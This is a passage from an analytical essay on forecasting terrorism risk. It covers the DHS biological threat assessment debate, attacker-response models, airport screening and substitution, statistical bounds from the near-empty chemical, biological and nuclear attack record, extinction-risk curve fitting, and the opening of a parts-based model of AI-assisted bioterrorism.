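In response to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) conceded one mathematical mistake, which it said had not affected the results, and pointed out that a simpler analysis run alongside the tree had confirmed 75–80% of the rankings. Its main defence was that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists want and how they decide. DHS also objected that the committee's preferred models assume attackers always know which choices will kill the most people. It argued that a biological attack has many steps with unintuitive results, and that even the US government,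 after a decade of modelling, could not always predict the consequences.

Both objections have some force, and DHS recalled that one committee member had himself argued that an analyst could build the attackers' reasoning into an estimate. But an estimate made this way stays the same when the defences change, unless someone asks the analyst again.

In 2010 Barry Ezell and four colleagues, one of whom had managed the assessment at DHS, published a defence of the method. They argued that all probabilities are conditional on what is known now, and that conditioning works the same way for terrorists as for storms or machines. On this view, an estimate describes the risk under present defences, and analysts revise it when those defences change. Clauset and Woodard similarly called their forecasts conditional on historical prevention. This is hard to fault as a statement about probability, but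 revising the estimate requires knowing how attackers will respond to the new defences, and the original estimate contains no information about that.

### Rankings that defeat themselves

Brown and Cox (2011) replied with small invented examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Brown had sat on the committee and helped design one of the models it recommended, so each side was partly defending its own work.

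In the first example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail, so he carries out the third. The attacks ranked highest therefore have no chance of happening. A less confident attacker might instead copy whatever the experts thought most likely to succeed, and then even a random ranking would come true. In both cases, the ranking's accuracy doesn't depend on the experts' skill.

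These examples apply only if the attacker knows the ranking or can infer it from where the money goes. DHS classified its results, so an attacker is unlikely to know the ranking, but large spending programmes are hard to hide. Brown and Cox therefore gave another example, in which the attacker knows nothing about the defender's analysis.

An attacker has the resources for one of two attacks. Both sides believe that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and that either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which would cut its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would cut the death toll of either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed. An analyst who looks at the two percentages will predict attack B and advise the defender to use all its resources to protect against it.

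Suppose, however, that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case he uses it and succeeds. Otherwise he switches to A, which has a 30% chance of success. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while splitting the defence saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000).

| Defence | Lives saved if the attacker can't investigate | Lives saved if he learns whether B will work |
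|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Split between A and B | 480,000 | 576,000 |

The example shows that two defenders with identical and accurate estimates of success should sometimes act differently because the attacker can learn something they can't, but not that splitting is generally better. Concentrating on B would be right in both columns if A's chance of success were below about 19%. It would also be right if the attacker's research were less informative. For example, Brown and Cox consider research that moves B's chance to either 80% or 40% and A's to either 35% or 25%, so B is still the attacker's better choice whatever he finds.

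Brown and Cox solve the example with ordinary conditional probabilities, and an event tree with a branch for the attacker's research would give the same result, so the example does not show that probabilities are the wrong tool. The main difficulty is that the defender may not know what research is possible. In that case, Brown and Cox recommend listing all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad.

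They seem to be wrong that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both attacks. Their reason is that he will sometimes find that neither would work and give up, and this does reduce the chance of an attempt from 100% to 72%. But every attempt then succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is also 72%, compared with 60% for an attacker who can't investigate at all.

### What past success rates leave out

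In another of Brown and Cox's examples, a defender has data on 2,111 past attacks of two types and can afford to improve defences against one type. The attackers were either elite or ordinary, but the defender has only the totals in the bottom row.

| Attackers | Type A: successes | Type B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
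| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type A's overall success rate is about four times type B's, so the defender strengthens defences against type A. But type B attacks succeed more often for both groups of attackers. Their overall success rate is lower only because ordinary members carried out nearly all of them. If the new defences push everyone towards type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

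Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it can happen with any pooled record. The predicted doubling is less certain than the reversal, because it assumes that a thousand elite attacks would succeed as often as the eleven on record. Those attackers may have picked eleven unusually easy opportunities. They also chose B only about once in ninety attacks, which is puzzling if B really was so much better for them. They must have wanted something from type A that a success rate does not measure, perhaps a larger death toll.

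The success rate also depends on how long attackers are willing to wait. A group that strikes only when it is nearly sure of success will make few attacks, most of them successful, while a less patient group facing the same defences will attack more often and fail more often. A fall in the number of attacks can therefore result from better defences or more careful attackers, and an analyst cannot tell which from the number alone.

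Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, objected that analysts do take terrorists' knowledge into account and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work at full scale. They also said Brown and Cox had no proof that intelligence judgements are worse than random guesses. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that nobody can account for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. For the comparison with guessing, they relied on research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that experts predict political events poorly.

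They are right about counterexamples, but these show only that a method can fail, not that it usually does. Neither side tested its method on a set of real attacks. Tetlock's research covered political forecasts in general, so it gives reason to doubt the specialists' figures but doesn't measure how inaccurate they were.

The most useful evidence in the exchange was an evaluation, quoted by Brown and Cox, of a Pentagon-funded system for predicting political crises. The system's developers were aiming for 80% accuracy and found that they could get close with a crude model based largely on whether a country had been in crisis before. Such a model necessarily misses every new conflict and every end to an existing one. Forecasts of terrorist attacks based on recent frequencies have the same weakness.

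### Models in which the attacker chooses

The committee wanted DHS to model the attacker's decision directly. In the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the most developed proposal is a defender-attacker-defender model. The defender first chooses investments too large to hide. The attacker sees them and picks the attack with the highest expected damage. The defender then limits the damage with whatever the earlier investments have made available. If D(d, a) is the expected damage from attack a against defence d, and M(d, a) is the most that the response can save, the defender looks for the d that minimises

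max over a of [D(d, a) − M(d, a)].

Brown and Cox's example of two attacks, A and B, can show how much the attacker's response matters if his aim is changed. In their version he cares only about success, so the defences don't influence him, because they reduce deaths but not his chance of success. If he instead wanted to kill as many people as possible and couldn't investigate in advance, his choice would depend on the defences. If the defender spent everything on B, attack B would kill 60,000 people on average and attack A 300,000, so he would switch to A. If the defender split the spending, his best choice would be B, which would kill 120,000 on average. An analyst who had fixed the probability of B at 100% would have expected 60,000 deaths under the concentrated defence, a fifth of the true figure.

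The model needs a list of possible defences with their costs, a list of attacks with the resources each requires, the attackers' budget, and damage estimates for every combination. It doesn't require a probability for each attack, but it does require an assumption about what the attackers want. The committee assumed that they want whatever the defender most wants to prevent, and noted that the defender will do at least as well if the attackers want something else. This assumption makes the model a cautious planning tool but a poor forecast, as DHS had complained, because real attackers misjudge consequences and have aims other than maximising deaths.

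Standard game theory makes the stronger assumption that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least that both share the same probabilities for whatever they don't know. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider this unrealistic for opponents who hide their intentions. In their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, the analyst advises only one side and treats the other side's aims as uncertain.

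They illustrate this with undercover marshals on airliners. In their example, marshals cut a hijacker's chance of success from 80% to 10%. Given the values assigned to each outcome, which allow for cost, marshals are worth having if the chance of an attempted hijacking is above about 31%. To estimate that chance, the analyst describes a range of possible attackers by how much they would value a successful hijacking, how likely they think it is to succeed with and without marshals, and how likely they think marshals are to be aboard. A computer can then draw attackers from this range and work out each one's best choice. The proportion who would attempt a hijacking is the estimated probability of an attempt.

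This has an advantage over a fixed probability because, if better screening lowers a hijacker's chance of success, the estimated proportion who would try also falls, without new interviews. The inputs are still judgements, however, and the number needed grows quickly, because what the attacker expects depends on what he thinks the defender expects of him, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the analyst has no more information, use a neutral distribution at that level, and check whether the advice changes much when they vary it.

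These models compare attacks, or give the chance that an existing attacker will choose a particular one, but they don't estimate how many attacks to expect in a year. The committee even told DHS to delete the stage of its tree that estimated how often terrorists would attempt attacks. Estimating the hazard still requires an overall rate, and past attacks remain the obvious source for it.

### Metal detectors and what replaced hijackings

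Economists have looked for real shifts of this kind since the 1970s, mostly in the record of hijackings. The United States began screening all airline passengers in January 1973. In 1978, the economist William Landes found that hijackings from American airports had dropped steeply afterwards, but he did not examine what the hijackers might have done instead.

Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied that question using data on transnational attacks, which involve more than one country. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared four policies adopted between January 1973 and April 1986: metal detectors, better protection for US embassies, tougher American laws and the bombing of Libya. Metal detectors were the most successful. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, then studied six policies using quarterly counts of attacks for 1968–1988. They used a vector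 autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from recent numbers of every type, and tested whether the levels shifted when a policy began. After metal detectors were introduced, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, while kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose.

The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that each hijacking prevented led to one other event, such as a kidnapping. If so, the detectors did not reduce the number of incidents. They may still have reduced the danger of mass casualties, because a hijacker holds a planeload of people and a kidnapper usually holds one.

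Substitution can also make attacks deadlier. In an account by the US National Science Foundation, which funded some of this research, Sandler concludes that when terrorists turned from protected buildings to people, there may have been fewer incidents, but they caused more casualties. Metal detectors at airport gates, for example, cannot detect a bomb in a checked suitcase. According to the National Research Council, the suitcase bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 entered the system in Malta, on an airline with minimal security, and changed planes at Frankfurt and London without inspection. It killed 270 people, far more than any hijacking had until then.

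The evidence that detectors reduced hijackings is fairly good, and the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions rates airport screening as "Promising" for that purpose. The evidence on what the hijackers did instead is weaker. In February 1973, a few weeks after screening began, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, many of whom had been trying to reach Cuba, so quarterly data can't separate the effect of the agreement from that of screening. Many of those hijackers were also fugitives or extortionists, who had no reason to take up assassination once planes became harder to seize. And a detector at an airport can't directly protect a diplomat, so the fall in diplomatic incidents suggests either that the two types of attack tend to rise and fall together or that something else changed in 1973.

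Enders and Sandler did find that some types of attack are complements, which become more common together. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure, and treats displacement from hijacking to other attacks only as a possibility. In *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism*, Clauset, Heger and colleagues (2010) argue from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict that attackers also change methods because of competition between groups and their standing with the public. A change in the mix of attacks after a new defence therefore does not by itself prove that the defence caused it.

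### Hijackings, suicide bombings, vehicles and drones

The mix of attack methods has changed a great deal over the past half-century. Hijackers tried to seize more than 80 aircraft worldwide in 1969, but only a handful in a typical year of the 2010s. Before 2001 most hijackers wanted money, passage or the release of prisoners, and airlines trained their crews to cooperate because that usually got people home. The number of past hijackings was therefore a guide to the rate of hostage-taking, but a poor guide to the danger of someone using an airliner as a weapon. Passengers' response changed on 9/11 itself, when those on the fourth plane learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back. Airlines later fitted stronger cockpit doors. Hijackers since 2001 have therefore faced different defences, which makes hijacking rates before and after that year hard to compare.

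Suicide bombings were almost unknown in modern terrorism until the early 1980s. In October 1983 truck bombers in Beirut killed 241 American and 58 French servicemen. The method spread over the next two decades, became common in Iraq after 2003, and declined after Islamic State lost its territory there and in Syria. Suicide bombers still killed more than 90 people at Kerman in Iran in January 2024 and at least 25 at a church in Damascus in June 2025.

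Driving into crowds was a minor form of terrorism until the mid-2010s. In July 2016 a truck driver in Nice killed 86 people, and in January 2025 another driver killed 14 in New Orleans. Drones began causing mass casualties even later. Islamic State used small commercial drones in the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Drone attacks killed dozens of people at a military graduation in Homs, Syria, in October 2023, and more than 70 at a mosque in El Fasher, Sudan, in September 2025. Both attacks took place during civil wars, and responsibility for the first remains unclear, so whether they count as terrorism depends on a database's rules.

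A forecast based on each attack type's average share in RAND's data for 1968–2007 would have predicted no drone attacks, almost no vehicle attacks and far too many hijackings. Screening probably explains much of the fall in hijackings, but cheaper technology contributed a lot to the rise in drone attacks, which no measure of past defences would have predicted.

### Are totals more stable than types?

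If attackers respond to a defence by switching methods, the total number of attacks should be steadier than the number of each type. Suppose a country has 40 attacks a year, ten of them of one type, and a new defence prevents nine of those ten. If eight of the nine groups involved switch to other methods, the country will have 39 attacks the next year. A forecast based on past years would be one attack too high for the total, ten times too high for the protected type, and about a fifth too low for all other types combined.

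The worldwide record does not fit this pattern. RAND's total rose twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, much of it because of war, which was as large a change as the fall in hijackings since 1969. The total number of attacks is probably steadier than the number of each type when the same groups face a new obstacle, but probably no steadier when groups form, collapse or go to war. *A transformation of political violence?* (Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri, 2026) examines whether organisations also substitute between terrorism and civil war. If they do, even the total number of terrorist attacks would cover only part of their violence.

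*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) distinguishes defensive measures, which make attacks harder to carry out or less likely to succeed, from offensive ones, which aim to capture or kill terrorists and destroy their resources. A barrier outside one building mainly redirects attackers to other targets. An offensive that deprives a group of money and members can reduce all of its activity, though it may also provoke retaliation. An analyst can therefore use the past total number of attacks to predict the future total with some confidence after new defensive measures, if the groups and their resources are much as before, but not after a major group is destroyed or a war breaks out.

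The share of each attack type needs much more caution, particularly when a defence targets that type. Hijackings may have been rare since screening began because nobody wanted to hijack planes, or because many people did but knew they would be caught. The low rate holds only while screening continues. Because the detectors helped to produce that rate, it is not evidence that an airport could safely remove them. The same problem arises with the claim that low death tolls reflect effective security.

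Extrapolating from small attacks to large ones has remained more reliable than one might expect as attackers' methods changed. The share of deadly attacks that killed at least ten people stayed near 8% while the weapons, groups and countries all changed. This is a reason to fit one curve to all attacks rather than forecast each type separately. But most of those attacks killed between ten and a few dozen people in places with weak defences. The frequency of the very largest attacks depends more on how attackers adapt to defences. On 9/11 the attackers exploited a policy of cooperating with hijackers that had protected passengers for decades, and on 7 October 2023 Hamas broke through a border barrier that Israel had come to rely on.

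## Chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, where the record is nearly empty

Chemical, biological and nuclear attacks have been too rare to study the way economists studied hijackings, which were common enough to measure how attackers responded to metal detectors. Terrorists have never set off a nuclear weapon, and the best-known attacks with germs or nerve gas, in Oregon, Japan and the eastern United States, killed fewer than 30 people in total. By comparison, coordinated vehicle bombings near Sinjar killed about 500 people on a single day in 2007. Yet the most alarming forecasts are mostly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so analysts have to base them on a few failures and many years without attacks.

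### What the attackers tried

In 1984 members of the Rajneesh movement, a religious group with a commune in Oregon, poisoned restaurant customers with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. They wanted to keep voters home during a local election. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. In *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, the arms-control specialist Leitenberg counts this as the first of only four significant attempts by non-state groups to develop or use biological agents. He notes that the attack failed to influence the election.

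The second was the work of Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members. According to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), the cult's leader wanted to start an apocalyptic war, and the cult turned to violence after failing to win seats in the Japanese parliament. Between 1990 and 1993 it tried to grow and spread the bacteria that cause botulism and anthrax. Leitenberg reports that it never obtained a harmful strain of either, and that its attempts to culture and disperse them also failed.

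The cult did more harm with sarin, a nerve agent. An attack in Matsumoto in June 1994 killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. A fourteenth victim died in 2020. The cult had prepared the Tokyo attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid. The sarin was of poor quality and the method of release was crude.

Al-Qaeda made the third attempt, in Afghanistan between 1997 and 2001. It too wanted anthrax and could not obtain a harmful strain. Leitenberg calls the work extremely incompetent and says it had barely begun when allied troops seized the site in December 2001.

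Of the four cases, only the anthrax letters of September and October 2001 killed anyone. Someone mailed a purified powder to several addresses in the United States, and 22 people fell ill and five of them died. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the culprit. He had worked for 27 years at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases. He died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

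Terrorists have used chemicals more often than germs. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in 2007, and Islamic State later used chlorine and mustard agent in Iraq and Syria. These attacks killed few people compared with the same groups' ordinary bombs.

### Persistent difficulty or near misses

The same cases support two opposite conclusions.

| Case | As evidence of difficulty | As evidence of a near miss |
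|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 1984 | Nobody died and the plot failed | The group wanted people ill rather than dead, and about 750 fell ill |
| Aum Shinrikyo's bacteria, 1990–1993 | Money, scientists and three years of work produced nothing harmful | The police did not stop the work |
| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin, 1994–1995 | Two attacks killed 22 people | Thousands were hurt in an attack that the cult had rushed |
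| Al-Qaeda's anthrax project, 1997–2001 | Four years passed without a harmful strain | It took a war to end the project |
| The anthrax letters, 2001 | The sender was almost certainly a trained scientist with a laboratory | One person may have been able to make the powder |

Leitenberg, writing in 2009, favours the first conclusion. He argues that no known terrorist group had mastered even elementary microbiology, and he found no evidence that any government had ever helped terrorists make biological weapons. He also rejects the National Research Council's advice that DHS model an adaptive attacker, because that would assume skills that no group had. In his view, the department's model measured only the country's vulnerability, since intelligence agencies probably had almost no information about which biological agents terrorists were pursuing.

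US officials drew the opposite conclusion. In July 2008 Jeffrey Runge, an assistant secretary at DHS, told Congress that terrorists had sought biological weapons and that the capability was within their reach. Leitenberg himself accepts that the Tokyo and anthrax attacks caused only a small fraction of the casualties they might have.

The argument that attacks will remain difficult is stronger for bacteria than for nerve gas. Of the four groups, only Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought mass death from a biological weapon, and both failed at the first step, so neither came close to succeeding. The sarin attacks, however, reached their targets and could have killed many more people with better preparation. The anthrax letters don't fit either conclusion well. Some of them warned the reader about the anthrax, so the low death toll may partly reflect the sender's intent and is poor evidence of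 how many people the powder could have killed.

Public alarm about these weapons may also lead more groups to seek them. Leitenberg quotes a 1999 message in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote that the group became aware of biological weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by worrying publicly about how easy they were to make. If so, forecasters' warnings can increase the number of attempts, and with it the risk of an attack.

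### What an empty record can establish

Suppose that no attack of some kind has happened in T years and that the hazard has been a constant λ per year. The chance of such an empty record is exp(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the hazard at which that chance falls to 5%:

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T, or about 3/T.

Fifty years without an attack are therefore still consistent with a risk of up to about 6% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in the next decade would be 45%. Lowering this upper bound to 1% a year would take 300 years without an attack, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000.

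The true hazard may be far below the bound. To estimate it from the same record, a forecaster needs a prior, which is an opinion about the hazard held before looking at the record. If the forecaster starts by treating every yearly probability as equally likely, then after fifty years without such an attack, the estimate for the next year is 1/52, or 1.9%. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to probabilities near zero and one and leads to an estimate of 1%.

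The upper bound also depends on which years are counted. If terrorists could plausibly have made a certain weapon only in the last 20 of the 50 years, the first 30 were certain to contain no attacks with it, and the upper bound for present conditions is 15% a year. An analyst who counts from the earliest date in the database will get a reassuringly low figure, partly because it includes years in which nobody could have succeeded.

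### Counting attempts as well as successes

The annual rate of successful attacks is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. A record with no successful attacks limits only our estimate of that product. Counting attempts, including failed ones, helps us estimate the two factors separately.

Suppose two kinds of attack have each gone fifty years without a success, but nobody has ever attempted the first, while groups have attempted the second 20 times and failed every time. The upper bound on the hazard is 6% a year for both. For the second kind, though, if p is the chance of success per attempt, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. So if intelligence services learn that a new group has started work on an attack, they have some grounds for thinking it will fail if it is the second kind, but none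 if it is the first.

Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought to cause mass death with bacteria, and both failed. With only two cases, the upper bound on the chance that the next such group succeeds is 78%, so the details of each failure matter more than the tally. A group's failure to obtain a harmful strain, for example, is evidence of how hard that step is, but almost no evidence about the later ones.

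Even the number of attempts is uncertain, because analysts must decide what counts as one. The Global Terrorism Database leaves out planning and buying supplies, so a project like al-Qaeda's would not appear in it. Leitenberg says officials treated jihadists' expressions of interest as intelligence, although these were mostly rhetoric and almost never mentioned a particular disease. In 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who had made ricin, a plant toxin. Analysts might count this as either a biological or a chemical attempt. Some attempts probably also stayed secret because they failed.

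A more basic problem, which Kallenborn and Ackerman raise, is that past failures may be a biased sample. A group that succeeds might have little in common with those that failed. Twenty failures by untrained cults would be weak evidence about a professional like the sender of the anthrax letters. The 14% bound depends on every attempt having the same chance of success, which is hard to believe here.

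### From past death tolls to human extinction

Some writers have tried to get around the shortage of relevant attacks by using data on all terrorist attacks. In December 2023 Vasco Grilo, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, published *Can a terrorist attack cause human extinction?*, which concluded from historical data that the probability is astronomically low. He expressed the deaths in past terrorist attacks as a fraction of the world's population, fitted 111 types of distribution to them, and used the results to estimate the yearly chance that an attack would kill everyone (Grilo, 2024, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*).

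His later analysis of war, *Can a war cause human extinction?*, used a similar method, and its figures show how much the result depends on each step.

1. He took the number of combatants who died in each of the 199 years from 1816 to 2014. In his preferred version he doubled it to allow for civilians, and he divided the result by the world's population.
2. He kept the deadliest 10% of years, because the extreme tail is what matters for extinction.
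3. A computer program found the best fit for each of the 111 types of curve.
4. For each curve, he calculated the chance that a year in the tail would kill everyone, and multiplied it by 10%, the chance that a year falls in the tail.
5. He took the median of the 100 curves that fitted best, which was about 1 in 16 trillion per year.

The result depends heavily on the last step. In the war analysis, 102 of the curves explained at least 99.7% of the variation in the data, yet their estimates of the yearly chance of extinction ran from zero to 15.7%, with five above 1%. The mean of the 102 must be at least 0.05% a year, more than seven billion times the median of 1 in 16 trillion. Grilo prefers the median because it stops a few extreme curves from dominating the answer. His critics reply that anyone who gives even a small weight to a high-risk curve cannot end up with a figure that low.

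Grilo has a good argument against the highest estimates. Some curves in his 2024 study of conflicts from 1400 to 2000 implied a 5% yearly chance of extinction, which would have given humanity about a 1 in 28 trillion chance of surviving those 601 years. But by the same rule of 3/T, 601 years of survival rule out only hazards above about 0.5% a year. A hazard of 0.05% a year is well below that limit, so survival doesn't settle the choice between the median and the mean.

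In the 2024 study he gave more weight to power laws fitted only to the most extreme years. A fit to the deadliest 32 years gave a yearly chance of about 1 in 110 billion. Aaron Clauset, who had fitted power laws to terrorist attacks, had already objected to this reasoning in comments on the war analysis, writing that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". He argued that the largest events are the most subject to chance, so data that truly follow a power law will often seem to fall away at the end. He also said that a high percentage of explained variation is weak evidence of a good fit when the data have a heavy tail.

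Grilo accepted that his estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He maintained that the tail must become thinner at some point, because no event can kill more people than exist. He is right, but a curve can stay within that limit and still give extinction a far higher probability than he did.

*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, extends a power law for more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to human extinction and gets a 3 in a billion chance over 50 years. Titotal advises readers not to take the number very seriously. The observed trend covers about three orders of magnitude, and the calculation extends it over seven more. The trend was also unstable, with the exponent α varying between about 1.5 and 3 during the period studied.

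Clauset and Woodard's middle scenario gives the same result as titotal's when α is 2.4. Only α varies in the table, and the world population is fixed at eight billion.

| α | Chance of an attack that kills everyone, over 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25% |
| 2.0 | 1 in 96,000 |
| 2.4 | 3 in a billion |
| 3.0 | 1 in 77 trillion |

The 25% estimate is not credible, but it comes from the same formula as the reassuring figures, with a value of α that the data once supported. Changing α alone changes the estimate for extinction by a factor of trillions, whereas changing the curve changed the estimate for a 9/11-sized attack by a factor of about three.

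### Ordinary machines and advanced AI

Even a curve that fits past deaths perfectly would be useless for predicting future deaths with different causes. Critics of Grilo's work on war used machines as an example. Someone could fit a curve to deaths from cars and factory accidents, which are a tiny fraction of the world's population, and conclude that advanced AI, being a machine, almost certainly can't cause human extinction. The arithmetic might be correct, but we can't infer from car deaths what a far more capable kind of machine could do. titotal makes a similar point about deaths from AI to date, which would probably imply a very low risk but would reflect only current technology.

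Nearly all the deaths in the databases come from bombs, guns and fire, which kill people near the attacker, whereas a contagious disease can keep spreading after the attack. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, the biosecurity researcher Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2023) considers using historical attacks to estimate the risk of engineered pandemics and notes that even the deadliest attack killed only about 3,000 people. As his title suggests, an engineered pandemic would lie outside the distribution of past attacks.

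Another critic proposed applying Grilo's method to deaths from asteroids over the past 200 years. It would give a near-zero chance of an impact that killed a billion people. Astronomers can estimate that chance better by counting asteroids and studying old craters, and they would not discard their estimate because the past 200 years were quiet.

Grilo replied that past wars are a much better guide to future wars than car accidents are to advanced AI. For AI, he suggested looking at how other species have gone extinct. He noted that weapons improved enormously between 1400 and 2000, but the share of humanity killed in conflicts showed no clear trend, perhaps because people also got better at protecting themselves. He accepted that new technology might justify a higher estimate than the historical one, but thought only extraordinary evidence could justify raising it by enough orders of magnitude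 to matter.

These replies work better for war than for terrorism. In the worst year of Grilo's war data, about 0.3% of humanity died, counting civilians, so extinction would kill about 330 times as many people. The 9/11 attacks killed about one person in two million. Grilo agreed that the asteroid comparison might suit his work on terrorism better than his work on war. The long record of improving weapons is also less relevant to terrorists, because it covers armies that already had the weapons, and the main question about terrorists is whether they will get them.

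In demanding extraordinary evidence, he also assumes that the historical figure is a reliable starting point. Equally good fits disagree by a factor of billions, so moving away from their median takes much less evidence than the figure of 1 in 16 trillion suggests. The fits do support the narrower conclusion that more attacks of the familiar kinds are extremely unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

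### Estimating the risk without a count

Kallenborn and Ackerman used a different method from Grilo's and reached a similar conclusion. Their study, published by Cambridge University Press, defines existential terrorism as action by a non-state group or individual that might cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. They ask who would want this, what abilities it would take and how much would depend on luck. They conclude that it is extremely unlikely in the near to medium term, but give no numerical estimate.

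They think some individuals almost certainly want to destroy humanity. Groups with that aim are much rarer, because several people have to share it, but at present they are far more likely than individuals to have the necessary abilities. They describe three routes to disaster. A direct or indirect attack, such as spreading an engineered disease or provoking a nuclear war, would take extraordinary skill or resources. Sabotaging a defence against some other disaster, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid, might take only modest skill, but it would matter only if the asteroid were on its way. Terrorists could also raise the risk unintentionally, for example by provoking a government into a reckless response.

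Grilo's data don't capture the indirect routes. The assassination in Sarajevo in June 1914 killed two people and helped to start the First World War. A list of attacks by death toll would include only those two deaths, so no curve fitted to it could reveal the danger that an attack might start a war. Grilo acknowledges that indirect effects might raise his estimate for war, but they seem more important for terrorism, where the governments that respond are much stronger than the attackers.

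Kallenborn and Ackerman also identify technologies that would change their assessment. They expect advances in biotechnology to reduce the skill needed for an attack, and say AI might also lower the barriers. Their ratings are their own judgements, which they call preliminary. They say that direct evidence of existential terrorism is impossible because nobody would survive to study it. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh finds the same difficulty with every possible cause of extinction, since each would require events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent.

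### Models that nobody can check

JASON found no credible method for anticipating terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction. It advised the Pentagon that nobody can validate a model for predicting an event that has never happened, and that users cannot rely on a model without validation. Even if someone had the right model, nobody would know until the attack took place, when it would be too late to act on the forecast.

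JASON disagreed with some specialists who had told it that the danger was too urgent for normal scientific standards, or that social scientists should aim to understand possibilities instead of making reliable predictions. It argued that weather forecasters and physicists also deal in probabilities, and others still check their forecasts against what happens. It compared the problem to curing cancer or predicting earthquakes, where progress comes in many small steps and skipping the tests would not speed it up.

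This argument applies equally to alarming and reassuring numbers. Nobody can check Grilo's 1 in 16 trillion, and nobody could have checked the experts' estimates of nuclear terrorism in advance, although the highest of those have since turned out to be poor predictions. Analysts can still know something about the risk, because an empty record of 50 years rules out a hazard of 20% a year, whatever model they use.

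JASON suggested that a model of very large attacks could be trusted somewhat if it predicted smaller events that happen often enough to check, stated how their frequency relates to that of larger ones, and gave reasons to think that both have the same causes. Clauset and Woodard's curve meets the first two conditions for bombings, but it fails the third for a biological attack, which depends on obtaining a dangerous microbe.

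JASON therefore recommended working on smaller, well-defined parts of the problem that researchers can test. For biological weapons, these might include how often groups that seek a dangerous agent obtain one, how often the authorities notice the attempt, and how much trained people outperform untrained ones at a harmless task of similar difficulty. Researchers would have far more cases of each to study than they have of mass-casualty biological attacks, either from past events or from experiments.

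## Risk models built from parts, and their use for AI-assisted biological attacks

Terrorists have never started a mass-casualty epidemic, so analysts have no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. They can count other things that bear on the risk, such as how many people have the relevant training and how often past plotters obtained the weapon they wanted. A model built from parts estimates these quantities separately and multiplies them. DHS's event tree was an elaborate example. A simpler version estimates how many people could carry out an attack, what fraction of them would try in a given year, how often they would succeed and how many people would die in each successful attack.

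Splitting the risk into separate factors lets an analyst change those that a new technology affects and leave the rest at their historical values, rather than guess how far the technology should raise a single overall frequency. But multiplying the factors also compounds their errors. If the 90% interval for each of six independent factors runs from a third of the estimate to three times it, the interval for their product runs from about a fifteenth to fifteen times.

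*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses this approach to estimate the risk that one person, or a group of up to five, would make a virus and start an epidemic that killed more than 10,000 people. The model leaves out governments, larger organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo, and agents that do not spread from person to person, such as the anthrax in the 2001 letters. Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy.

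### Multiplying through the baseline

Righetti's estimate of yearly deaths is the product of six factors:

A × L × O × R × E × D.

A is the number of people with the education and money to try. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it. R is the share who would try in a given year, E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. The table multiplies his central estimates of A, L, O and R for each of three groups.

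| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else with the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could do both | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Would try in a given year (R) | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
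| Expected releases per year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |

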